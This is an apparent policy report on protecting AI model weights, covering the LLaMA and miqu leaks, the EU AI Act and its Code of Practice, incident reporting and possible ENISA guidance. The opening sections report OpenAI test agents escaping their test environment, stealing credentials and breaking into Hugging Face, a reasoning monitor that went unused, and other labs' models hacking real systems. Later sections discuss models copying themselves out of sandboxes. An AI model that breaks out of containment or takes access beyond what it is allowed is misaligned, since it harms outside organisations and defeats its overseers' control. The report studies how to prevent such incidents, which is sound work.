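Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert. In that time, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 1.2 terabytes, enough for some full-size leading models. To prevent even a 100-gigabyte version from being copied out in those eleven days, OpenAI would have needed to limit outgoing traffic to less than 1 megabit per second. A company that detects intruders this slowly can't rely on an outbound limit to give it time to respond.

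Stopping the test on 27 June or isolating the test environment better would probably have prevented the breach. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

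Logs helped identify the source of the attack but did not stop it. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which connected the agents to the intrusion. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

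A registry of copies would have been most useful after the attack. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down another low-traffic checkpoint from the same family, which it had found in the meantime. With a complete registry, staff would have found it on the first day. The registry would also need to record which models derive from which, because OpenAI also had to stop models built from the research model.

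OpenAI has since moved that family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and begun changing the encryption keys. It took these steps to contain the model, and they are not evidence of a theft, although a company would do the same after one. The stray checkpoint suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to identify quickly which copies a thief could have reached.

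The incident has drawn more official attention than the miqu leak did. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Sabin reports that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

### Leaks from authorised recipients

LLaMA and miqu both appear to have leaked from copies that Meta and Mistral had willingly sent out. The unauthorised release came later, from someone else's computer, so SL5 security at Meta's data centres would not have prevented the LLaMA leak.

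A legal duty limited to the developer's own systems would cover neither case. Meta could have complied with such a law and still lost control of LLaMA within a week. A legislature would have to extend the duty to copies held by others, either by making the provider answer for its recipients or by regulating the recipients directly. The first option gives the provider a reason to send out fewer copies. The second places the duty on the people who can secure the machines, but it could subject a university laboratory to rules written for a large AI company.

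Banning such copies altogether would also have drawbacks, as the Hugging Face breach illustrates. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. Banks, hospitals and ministries can have similar reasons to want a model on their own premises. Their suppliers then depend on tracing customer copies, which can help to identify a leaker but cannot get the file back.

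### The record of confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. The LLaMA and miqu leaks don't contradict this, because nobody is known to have broken into a developer's systems to get the weights. They are presumably the leaks RAND meant when it counted "at least one" and "arguably two". The Hugging Face breach doesn't contradict it either, unless a later investigation finds that the agents copied somebody's private model.

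The weights of a leading closed model have very probably never been stolen and posted where anyone could download them. Users would have noticed within days, as they did with LLaMA and miqu.

The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the leakers advertised them, so these cases are much weaker evidence about thieves who keep what they steal. A spy agency or a rival company would run the model privately on its own machines, where outsiders could not compare its answers with the original's. If the thief did offer the model to the public, it could first retrain the model to disguise its origin.

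The developer, too, may not know whether its weights have been stolen. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, even though they caused an outage, set off alerts and attacked another company. A careful human thief would attract less attention. A company that discovers an intrusion may still be unable to prove that the weights were taken, particularly if its logs are incomplete. If it can prove the theft, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet unless a law or contract requires disclosure.

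The lack of publicly confirmed secret thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. If each theft had a 10 per cent chance of being publicly confirmed, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that none of five thefts had been. The 10 per cent figure is invented for illustration, but a much higher one would be hard to defend for operations by the most capable states.

Some indirect evidence suggests otherwise. In September 2026, American agencies accused six China-based companies of distillation. A company that already had a model's weights would have less need to distil it, so those companies probably lacked the current weights of the models they were copying. But intelligence services keep some discoveries secret to protect their sources, and a government might hold weights without sharing them with its companies.

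## The EU AI Act and the security commitment in its Code of Practice

When LLaMA and miqu leaked, no EU or American law specifically required Meta or Mistral to protect their weights. The EU has had such a law since August 2025, when the parts of its AI Act on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began to apply. The Act's wording on security is very short, and most of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

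### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure cyber and physical security (CSET, 2025). The article requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not mention weights.

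The Act mentions weights in recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The recital lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model as risks for providers to consider, and securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as possible protections. A recital helps a court interpret an article but doesn't itself create a duty. Any dispute about a provider's security would therefore depend on the meaning of "adequate", which the Act doesn't define.

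The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years unless the European Commission updated it.

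New general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act's rules since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026.

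### What signing the Code changes

A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until a formal European standard exists, but it reserves the "presumption of conformity" for such standards, so CSET's use of that term for the Code is slightly too strong. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also stated that following the Code was not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In practice, a signatory can work from a known list of measures, while any other company has to persuade the regulator in its own way.

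Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which covers weights. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Article 55 still binds these companies if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

The Code has no penalties of its own, but a signatory that ignores it loses the easiest way to prove compliance and can expect questions about whether it meets its obligations under Article 55.

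### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its powers are meant to escalate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can first demand documents and information, and fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

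The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These powers are better suited to examining a model's behaviour than the security of its weights. Evaluating a model can show whether it helps people build weapons, but not whether a bribed engineer could copy it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. It does not explicitly let the AI Office inspect a data centre or hire people to attack one, so the Office will depend heavily on documents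 from the provider when it assesses security.

The AI Office also needs staff to read those documents. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people in the office worked on AI safety in June 2026. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR, but it soon used its formal powers too. In late August 2026 the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some providers received no request because they had already been in close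 dialogue with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The first of the three topics in the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question is mainly about containing models, but good isolation also hinders intruders. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules so far.

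The inquiry could fail because of the Act's scope. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

The start date of this duty matters for weights because a model is most worth stealing shortly before its release, when nobody outside the company has anything as good. A duty that began on launch day would come too late. Signatories to the Code have less room to argue that the duty begins only at launch, because they promised to protect their models throughout development as well.

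### The Security Goal

Security is the sixth of the ten commitments in the European Commission's chapter. Signatories must keep the risk from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level, from development until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them.

Each provider starts by defining a Security Goal, which states which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must take account of what the provider's models can do now and are likely to do later. It must cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and any other attackers the provider expects.

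A non-state external threat is an operation roughly comparable to one by ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This definition nearly matches RAND's OC3, except that it excludes insiders and gives the budget in euros instead of dollars. Because the operation only has to be "roughly comparable", the definition could also cover one person directing capable AI agents.

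The definition of insider threats has no such limits on people or money. It covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, senior management, and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems, as well as accidental leaks.

This minimum covers more threats than some companies' own standards. Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover theft by employees who have access to the systems that process the weights, but the Code does. Anthropic signed the Code, so the Security Goal it reports to the AI Office should go further than ASL-3. xAI's published aim of stopping a motivated non-state attacker would also have to cover its own staff.

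The Code does not list state attackers among the threats that every provider must defend against. A provider has to include them only if they count as "other expected threat actors", and the company that would pay for the defences is the first to judge whether they do. A leading developer would find it hard to claim in 2026 that it expects no attention from foreign intelligence services. But the Code doesn't specify how capable a state attacker the provider must be able to stop, and RAND's scale puts routine state operations and top-priority ones in different classes.

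### Appendix 4, group by group

Appendix 4 of the chapter lists objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. A provider may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but has to justify the change in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office before placing a model on the market. For example, the appendix calls for storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. A provider that keeps its keys in a separate hardware security module should have little trouble justifying the substitution.

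The group that matters most for theft contains six measures for protecting unreleased weights:

| Objective | Listed measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations where weights are stored | How often to check it; whether to record which models derive from which |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | How fast anyone must respond |
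| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module | Exceptions, since the duty applies "as appropriate" |
| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only to non-persistent memory | What counts as legitimate use |
| Protect weights during use | Confidential computing in hardware-based, attested environments | When it is "appropriate" |
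| Keep intruders away from the machines | Access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces for required staff only, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices | How often to inspect |

The registry fills the most important gap in the Frontier Model Forum's brief. An auditor can compare it with what is on the company's machines, and a single unlisted copy is a clear failure. The registry has to include all devices and locations where model weights are stored, but it is less clear whether this includes a customer's own servers.

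The listed copying alert covers only copying to unmanaged devices, which are devices the company does not administer, such as an employee's own laptop. The alert need not go off if a thief first copies the weights to a poorly guarded server that the company does manage.

Non-persistent memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a stolen disk or a discarded server holds no readable weights. The provider needs confidential computing to protect the weights from an intruder who controls the running machine. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a provider can argue that its chips don't support it well enough yet.

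The other four groups support these measures. General security covers strong login methods, separate guest networks, email filters, rules for portable drives and regular software updates. The provider must explicitly authorise all software and people that can reach the weights while a model is running, check the list at least every six months and have the software reviewed for leaks. It must also harden these connections, for example by capping how fast data can come out, and limit how many people can bypass them.

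The appendix's measures against insiders include background checks for anyone who has or might get access to the weights, and training to recognise threats. The provider must run models in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop the models from copying themselves out, and must check training data for tampering.

The last group of measures is meant to show that the defences work. It includes staged attacks by hired testers, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of employees' integrity, and a security team that watches for intrusions on all networks and devices. Independent reviews are compulsory only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. The largest companies, whose weights are the most valuable, can most easily claim that they don't need outside reviewers.

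Appendix 4 does not list two-person approval, which both the Forum and Anthropic treat as basic. A provider may need it anyway, because the Code requires measures that meet the Security Goal and the listed ones are only the minimum. A company that followed the whole appendix but let an engineer export the weights without a second person's approval would struggle to show that it was protected against insiders.

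### How the text changed after March 2025

Companies and other commenters complained that the second draft of the Code prescribed security measures too closely. The European Commission's third draft, of March 2025, therefore required an outcome, RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), and kept the measures only as examples. The final version, published in July, removed the RAND level and made the measures the default again.

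| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum protection | At least RAND's SL3 "or equivalent" | A Security Goal that covers the listed kinds of attacker |
| State attackers | Research and measures in line with at least SL4 if the provider foresees attackers of RAND's OC4 class | Included if the provider expects them |
| Individual measures | Examples | Required unless the provider justifies an equivalent |
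| Assets named for protection | Unreleased weights, algorithmic insights, training data and training code | The model and its infrastructure, with detailed measures mainly for weights |
| Confidential computing | If feasible | As appropriate |
| Models weaker than an open-weight one | Covered | Exempt |
| Role of RAND's study | Sets the minimum | An example of guidance in the Model Report |

The Code now mentions RAND's study only in the rules for the Model Report, as an example of the standards or guidance that a provider may use for comparison. The provider must describe how far its security measures match relevant standards or guidance, but it doesn't have to reach any particular level.

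The change matters less than it seems for non-state attackers, because a provider that can stop ten professionals with €1 million, as well as its own insiders, has roughly reached SL3 under another name. The final text is stricter in one respect, because it requires the registry of copies, which was previously just one example among several. The drafters also added integrity tests for staff, checks for tampering with training data and a limit on how many people have unhardened access.

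The final text is weaker than the March draft mainly at the top of the scale. The draft required a provider to work towards SL4 if it could reasonably foresee a standard operation by a leading state-backed group. Under the final text, the provider says which states it expects to face, and it is up to the AI Office to object. Without a named level, providers are also harder to compare, because they can describe their Security Goals in different terms. One advantage of the final text is that it does not tie the Code to RAND's 2024 scores.

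### The exemption for models that open ones have overtaken

The commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. The March draft had no such exemption.

Suppose a provider released a closed-weight model in December 2025, when it was the best in the world, and still sells access to it in December 2026. If the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute found for cyber capability also applied to other skills, an open-weight model would have caught up between April and July 2026. The exemption requires an open-weight model that is better, so the next slight improvement would end the provider's commitment. The provider could then stop updating the registry, decrypt the stored copies and let more staff handle them while customers were still using the model.

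At that pace, the commitment protects a leading model during development and for less than a year after its release. The period gets shorter if open-weight models catch up faster. It also depends on other companies' decisions, because a single open-weight release by a developer in China or the United States can end the commitment for every weaker model.

Deciding whether a model is inferior is hard because the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. A closed model might be worse than an open one at programming but better at biology. Elsewhere, the chapter says that a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one only if it scores no higher than that model on benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities. The exemption has no such test. It also doesn't require providers to tell the AI Office when they start relying on the exemption, although the Model Report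 should eventually reveal the change.

Under the Code's glossary, each such comparison covers a single version of a model. Developers often keep an internal version without safeguards, which may be much better at dangerous tasks than the public version. The public version could then be exempt while the internal one is not, even though their weights are nearly identical and a thief could retrain the public version to remove its safeguards.

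Another problem is that a leak could trigger the exemption, which refers to weights that are publicly available for download and does not require their owner's consent. Under a literal reading, if someone posted a leading model's weights as a torrent, every provider with a weaker model would be released from the commitment. The AI Office could reject this reading because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, but a clearer text would have avoided the question.

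**The case for the exemption.** A thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. Protecting it would cost money and slow down researchers without making anyone safer, and the Act requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risk. Security teams are also small, and protecting last year's model takes time away from protecting the next one, which is far more attractive to a thief. The experts who drafted the Code took a similar view of systemic risk in general and wanted the duties to apply only to dangers specific to the most advanced models.

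The case against relaxing the rules for old models is that a stolen old model can help a thief attack a new one. Providers often build new models from earlier weights, so a thief can privately search the old model for weaknesses and try them on the new one. The two models may also run on the same machines, in which case relaxed rules for the old one give an intruder a way towards the new one. And if the comparison is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake after a theft.

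The argument for the exemption is sound if the open model is more capable in every dangerous area. The objections are mainly about how to establish this, and three conditions would answer most of them. The Code could require the provider to show that the open model is at least as capable in each of the Code's named risk areas, to notify the AI Office before relaxing any protection, and to keep protecting any model that shares weights or machines with a newer one. Even without these conditions, the exemption removes only the commitment in the Code. Article 55 still requires adequate security, although a provider could reasonably argue that very little is adequate when anyone can download an equally capable model.

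### Reporting a theft within five days

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. For a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", the first report is due within five days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

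The Code defines exfiltration broadly, to include access to the weights in their secure storage as well as their transfer out of it, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. A provider that finds an intruder on its weight servers therefore can't wait for proof that the weights were transferred out. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to start the five-day reporting period. This largely addresses the worry that a company would treat an unexplained transfer as only a warning sign and not report it.

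The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows them. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The five-day period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The nine days between the break-in and that discovery would not have counted, so a provider that monitors its systems badly has more time after a breach before it must report.

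### Does the Act itself require a report?

The Code binds only its signatories, and its deadlines for "serious incidents" depend on the Act's definition of that term. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list theft of weights. A theft may lead to such harm months later, but usually has not done so when the provider discovers it.

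Lawyers and analysts have argued about this since the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused none of the listed harms. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has stated in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding.

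OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, so nobody has had to settle the question. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company did not formally report a later security incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

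Even a signatory could argue that a theft without visible harm is not a serious incident, and that the five-day deadline therefore never begins, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. This argument is weak, since the Code explicitly names exfiltration of weights and that wording would have almost no effect if the argument were right. The argument is much stronger for a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta. The EU could close the gap by adding exfiltration of weights to the Act's definition of a serious incident, which would bind all providers, whether or not they have signed.

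## How ENISA guidance on model weights could be written

The Code of Practice leaves some details open, such as how often a provider must check its registry of copies. Technical guidance from ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, could fill such gaps. As of early December 2026, ENISA does not appear to have published any guidance on protecting model weights, and Appendix 4 of the Code still seems to be the most detailed official EU text on the subject. The agency's earlier work gives a good idea of the form its guidance could take.

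### What ENISA can and cannot do

The EU established ENISA in 2004. *Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026) describes the agency's work as contributing to policy, cooperating with member states and supporting certification schemes for digital products, services and processes. The European Commission asks for a certification scheme, ENISA drafts it and the Commission adopts it. Companies then choose whether to apply for a certificate, unless another law requires one.

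ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act; the AI Office does that for general-purpose models. A provider could ignore ENISA's guidance without breaking any law. If the AI Office announced that it would use the guidance to judge whether a provider's security is "adequate" under Article 55, the guidance would matter much more.

ENISA's recent AI work is mostly about defending against AI-powered attacks rather than securing the models themselves. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks the agency for advice on such attacks and on using AI safely in cyber defence. ENISA is also due to help write a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how European organisations can get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Blueprint should include security criteria for organisations that receive access. If any of them received a copy of the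 weights rather than just an account, the criteria could sensibly include rules for storing that copy.

### NIS2 and the places where weights are kept

Two EU cybersecurity laws already cover some organisations that hold model weights, although neither was written to protect them. The NIS2 directive covers the security of 18 critical sectors, including energy, health, public administration and digital infrastructure. Cloud and data-centre operators count as digital infrastructure. AI development is not a listed sector, so a developer that rents all its machines may fall outside NIS2 even though the company it rents from is covered.

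Organisations covered by NIS2 must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect their systems, and ENISA treats supply-chain security as an integral part of this duty. A cloud operator must therefore consider the security of the companies that provide its software, hardware and maintenance. Doing so helps protect against thieves who get in through a contractor, as they did at Target.

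The supply-chain duty in NIS2 covers an organisation's suppliers, not its customers. A developer that rents servers is the cloud operator's customer, so the duty doesn't oblige the operator to ask what the developer keeps on them. The operator must still secure its servers, which helps protect the weights, but NIS2 doesn't single out weights for more protection than other customer data.

When a hospital runs a licensed model on its own machines, the developer becomes the supplier, and the hospital has to consider the security of the developer's product as well as its own computers. But the hospital will naturally put patient records and working equipment first, and a stolen copy of the weights harms neither. ENISA could advise such organisations to treat weights as sensitive even when their theft would mainly hurt other people.

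National authorities supervise compliance with NIS2, and in July 2026 the Commission was still urging member states to write it into national law "as a matter of urgency". How well NIS2 protects model weights may therefore depend on the country where the data centre is.

### Does a licensed model count as a product?

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products instead of organisations. Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU will have to assess security risks, design against them and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover.

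A model that customers only reach over the internet is not a product by itself. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission's final guidance of July 2026 covers software that users obtain and run on their side, but not software they only access remotely.

A package that a customer installs on its own servers is harder to classify. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of "computer code". The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), in a draft from earlier that year, explains computer code as instructions in either a programming language or the binary form that a processor executes. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a bare weights file looks more like data than software.

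But developers rarely license the weights alone. The package usually includes a program that loads the weights and runs the model, which is certainly code. The draft treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product because the printer can't do its job without them. The same reasoning would make the weights part of the same product as the program, since the program is useless without them. This is probably the better reading, but the example concerns software, and the draft left the overlap with the AI Act to possible later guidance.

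Other details affect who is covered:

- **Test copies.** The draft excludes unfinished code that a company shares for testing or review, so a checkpoint sent to an outside evaluator would probably not count.
- **Restricted releases.** According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), code that a company shares only with paying customers or a limited group is not open source under the final guidance. A developer could not use the lighter open-source rules for a release as restricted as LLaMA's.
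- **Fine-tuned models.** CMS considers fine-tuning a strong sign of "substantial modification", which would give a downstream modifier the same duties as a manufacturer.
- **Phone apps.** A chatbot app is a product, and the Act extends to remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work. The servers that run the model might therefore fall under the Act through the app.

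If the package does count, the Act requires protecting the confidentiality of stored data, "personal or other", which could be read to include the weights. However, the law is mainly meant to protect users from flawed products rather than manufacturers from theft. A registry of copies would serve no purpose under the law either, because the draft treats the first release of a program as putting "a virtually infinite number of copies" on the market at once, and it doesn't matter who has them.

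The reporting duties are more immediately useful because they have applied since 11 September 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must notify ENISA and national response teams about severe incidents and about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in a licensed package to copy the weights from a hospital's server. The developer would have to warn ENISA within a day of learning that the flaw had been used, but would have five days under the Code to tell the AI Office about the theft, so ENISA might hear first. If a bribed engineer took the same weights from the developer, there would be no flaw to report. The theft might not be a "severe incident" either, because the Act defines that term by harm to the product's security, and the product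 would still work normally.

ENISA's reporting platform doesn't currently record when a manufacturer became aware of a problem, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to prove from its own records that it met the reporting deadline.

### The format of ENISA's NIS2 guidance

ENISA already has a good format for turning a short legal duty into something an engineer can carry out. *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025) explains how cloud operators, data centres and certain other digital businesses can meet a Commission regulation under NIS2. The regulation has 13 parts, from risk management to physical security.

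For each duty, ENISA's existing guidance quotes the binding text, then gives practical advice, examples of evidence that the measure is in place, and sometimes extra tips. A separate spreadsheet maps the duties to international standards, such as ISO 27001, and to national rules, so a company can reuse work it has already done.

Only the quoted regulation is binding. Companies may use other methods or evidence, and following all the advice does not prove that a company complies. Moulinos and Theocharidou warn supervisors that demanding every listed item of evidence would be "a very strict approach". National authorities decide how much evidence to ask for.

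The regulation requires an inventory of assets, which is similar to the Code's registry. The inventory must be complete, accurate and up to date, with a traceable record of changes. The advice suggests recording each asset's identifier, owner, location, security classification, relationship to other assets and, where relevant, end date. The tips recommend software that finds assets automatically and raises an alert when the records don't match.

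### An illustration: the registry of copies

The following example, which is not an ENISA text, puts the Code's registry measure into this format. Its figures are suggestions.

**Requirement (paraphrased from the Code).** Keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model weights are stored.

**Guidance**

- Give each copy an identifier, and record the model version, the model it derives from, the device, the site, the responsible person and the planned deletion date.
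- Include checkpoints, backups, compressed versions, fine-tuned versions, and copies held by cloud partners, evaluators and customers.
- Have the storage software create the entry before it writes the copy, and block copies that have no entry.
- Compare the registry with the contents of all company systems at least once a week.
- Treat an unlisted copy as a security incident, and begin investigating within 24 hours.
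- Limit who can read the registry, and let nobody erase its history.

**Examples of evidence**

- The registry and its history of changes.
- Results of the last 12 weekly comparisons, with a record of what staff did about each mismatch.
- Deletion records for copies past their planned date.
- Signed inventories from outside organisations that hold copies.
- The result of a test in which an auditor hides a harmless file in a weights format on a random server and times how long the company takes to find it.

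**Tips**

- Search for large files in common weights formats as well as for exact matches, because rounding the weights changes the file.
- Check switched-off machines and removable drives by hand.

ENISA guidance on model weights could map to point 12.4 of the NIS2 regulation's annex, control 5.9 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, and the asset management category of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0.

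The entry for the parent model would have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, when the company at first missed a related checkpoint. Entries need to be automatic because a training run that saved its weights every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints, too many to track by hand.

The hidden-file test is the most valuable evidence, because a provider can produce a tidy registry without knowing whether it is complete. Passing the test still wouldn't show that the provider can find a copy that is encrypted or split into fragments. The weekly comparison is too slow to detect a theft in progress, so a provider would also need alerts for copying.

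The illustration has a weaker legal basis than ENISA's NIS2 guidance, because it explains a voluntary code and not a binding regulation.

### A list, an attacker or a certificate

Guidance in this format could still be built around a fixed list of controls, a named attacker or certification to a standard. The choice affects what a company has to prove. A forgotten checkpoint on a test server shows the difference:

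| Basis of the guidance | Closest existing text | What might happen to the company with the forgotten checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of controls | The UK code and the ETSI standard | It passes if the inspector checks only that an inventory exists |
| A named attacker | The Code's Security Goal | It fails if hired attackers find the server, and passes if they don't |
| Certification to a standard | The draft European standard prEN 18282 | It keeps its certificate if the test server is outside the certified systems |

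The British government published the best-known list, its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, in January 2025. The code has 13 principles and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its requirements for developers include keeping an inventory of their assets and being able to track and secure them. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then based a European standard, EN 304 223, on the code.

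A list of this kind is cheap to follow and fairly easy to inspect. A small company learns what to do without studying foreign intelligence services. But ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) is a 16-page baseline for AI models and systems in general, so it can't require the costly measures that only a few leading developers need. It also excludes academics who build and test AI systems purely for research. ENISA should not copy that exclusion, because LLaMA leaked after Meta offered it to researchers.

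Lists also go out of date quickly. In *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), ENISA expected that open-weight models might match the leading models' capabilities within 9 to 12 months, a longer lag than AISI has measured for cyber skills. By November, ENISA was warning that AI is "industrialising" cyberattacks and shrinking the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). If a list gave companies 30 days to install a fix, that deadline could be dangerously long a year later.

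Guidance that specifies an attacker to defend against avoids some of this, because the company has to keep its defenses up to date with what that attacker can do. It can also set a higher standard for developers whose models are more dangerous. The Code lets each provider decide which states to expect attacks from. ENISA could set a common expectation instead, for example that a provider whose model can break into hardened networks should expect standard state operations (RAND's OC4).

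Providers' security is hard to verify, because ENISA can't send a team to attack a provider's data centre, and a provider that hires its own testers can choose undemanding ones. Guidance that describes attackers by their budgets would also become outdated as AI makes attacks cheaper. ENISA is well placed to address this second problem because it already studies real attacks for its threat reports. It could publish a yearly list of the attacks each class of attacker can carry out, which would provide the regular updates that RAND's 2024 scores lack.

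Certification gives customers and regulators a judgement from outside the company. It could also have more legal force than guidance, because under Article 55 only harmonised standards, which the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, give a presumption of conformity. No such standard for weights exists yet. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard under the AI Act, is due in January 2027 and does not have harmonised status. Its objective criteria for judging whether a solution meets a security goal would be useful, but it deals with AI systems and with attacks such as inputs designed to fool a model, so a company could meet it and still leave its weights open to theft by a single engineer.

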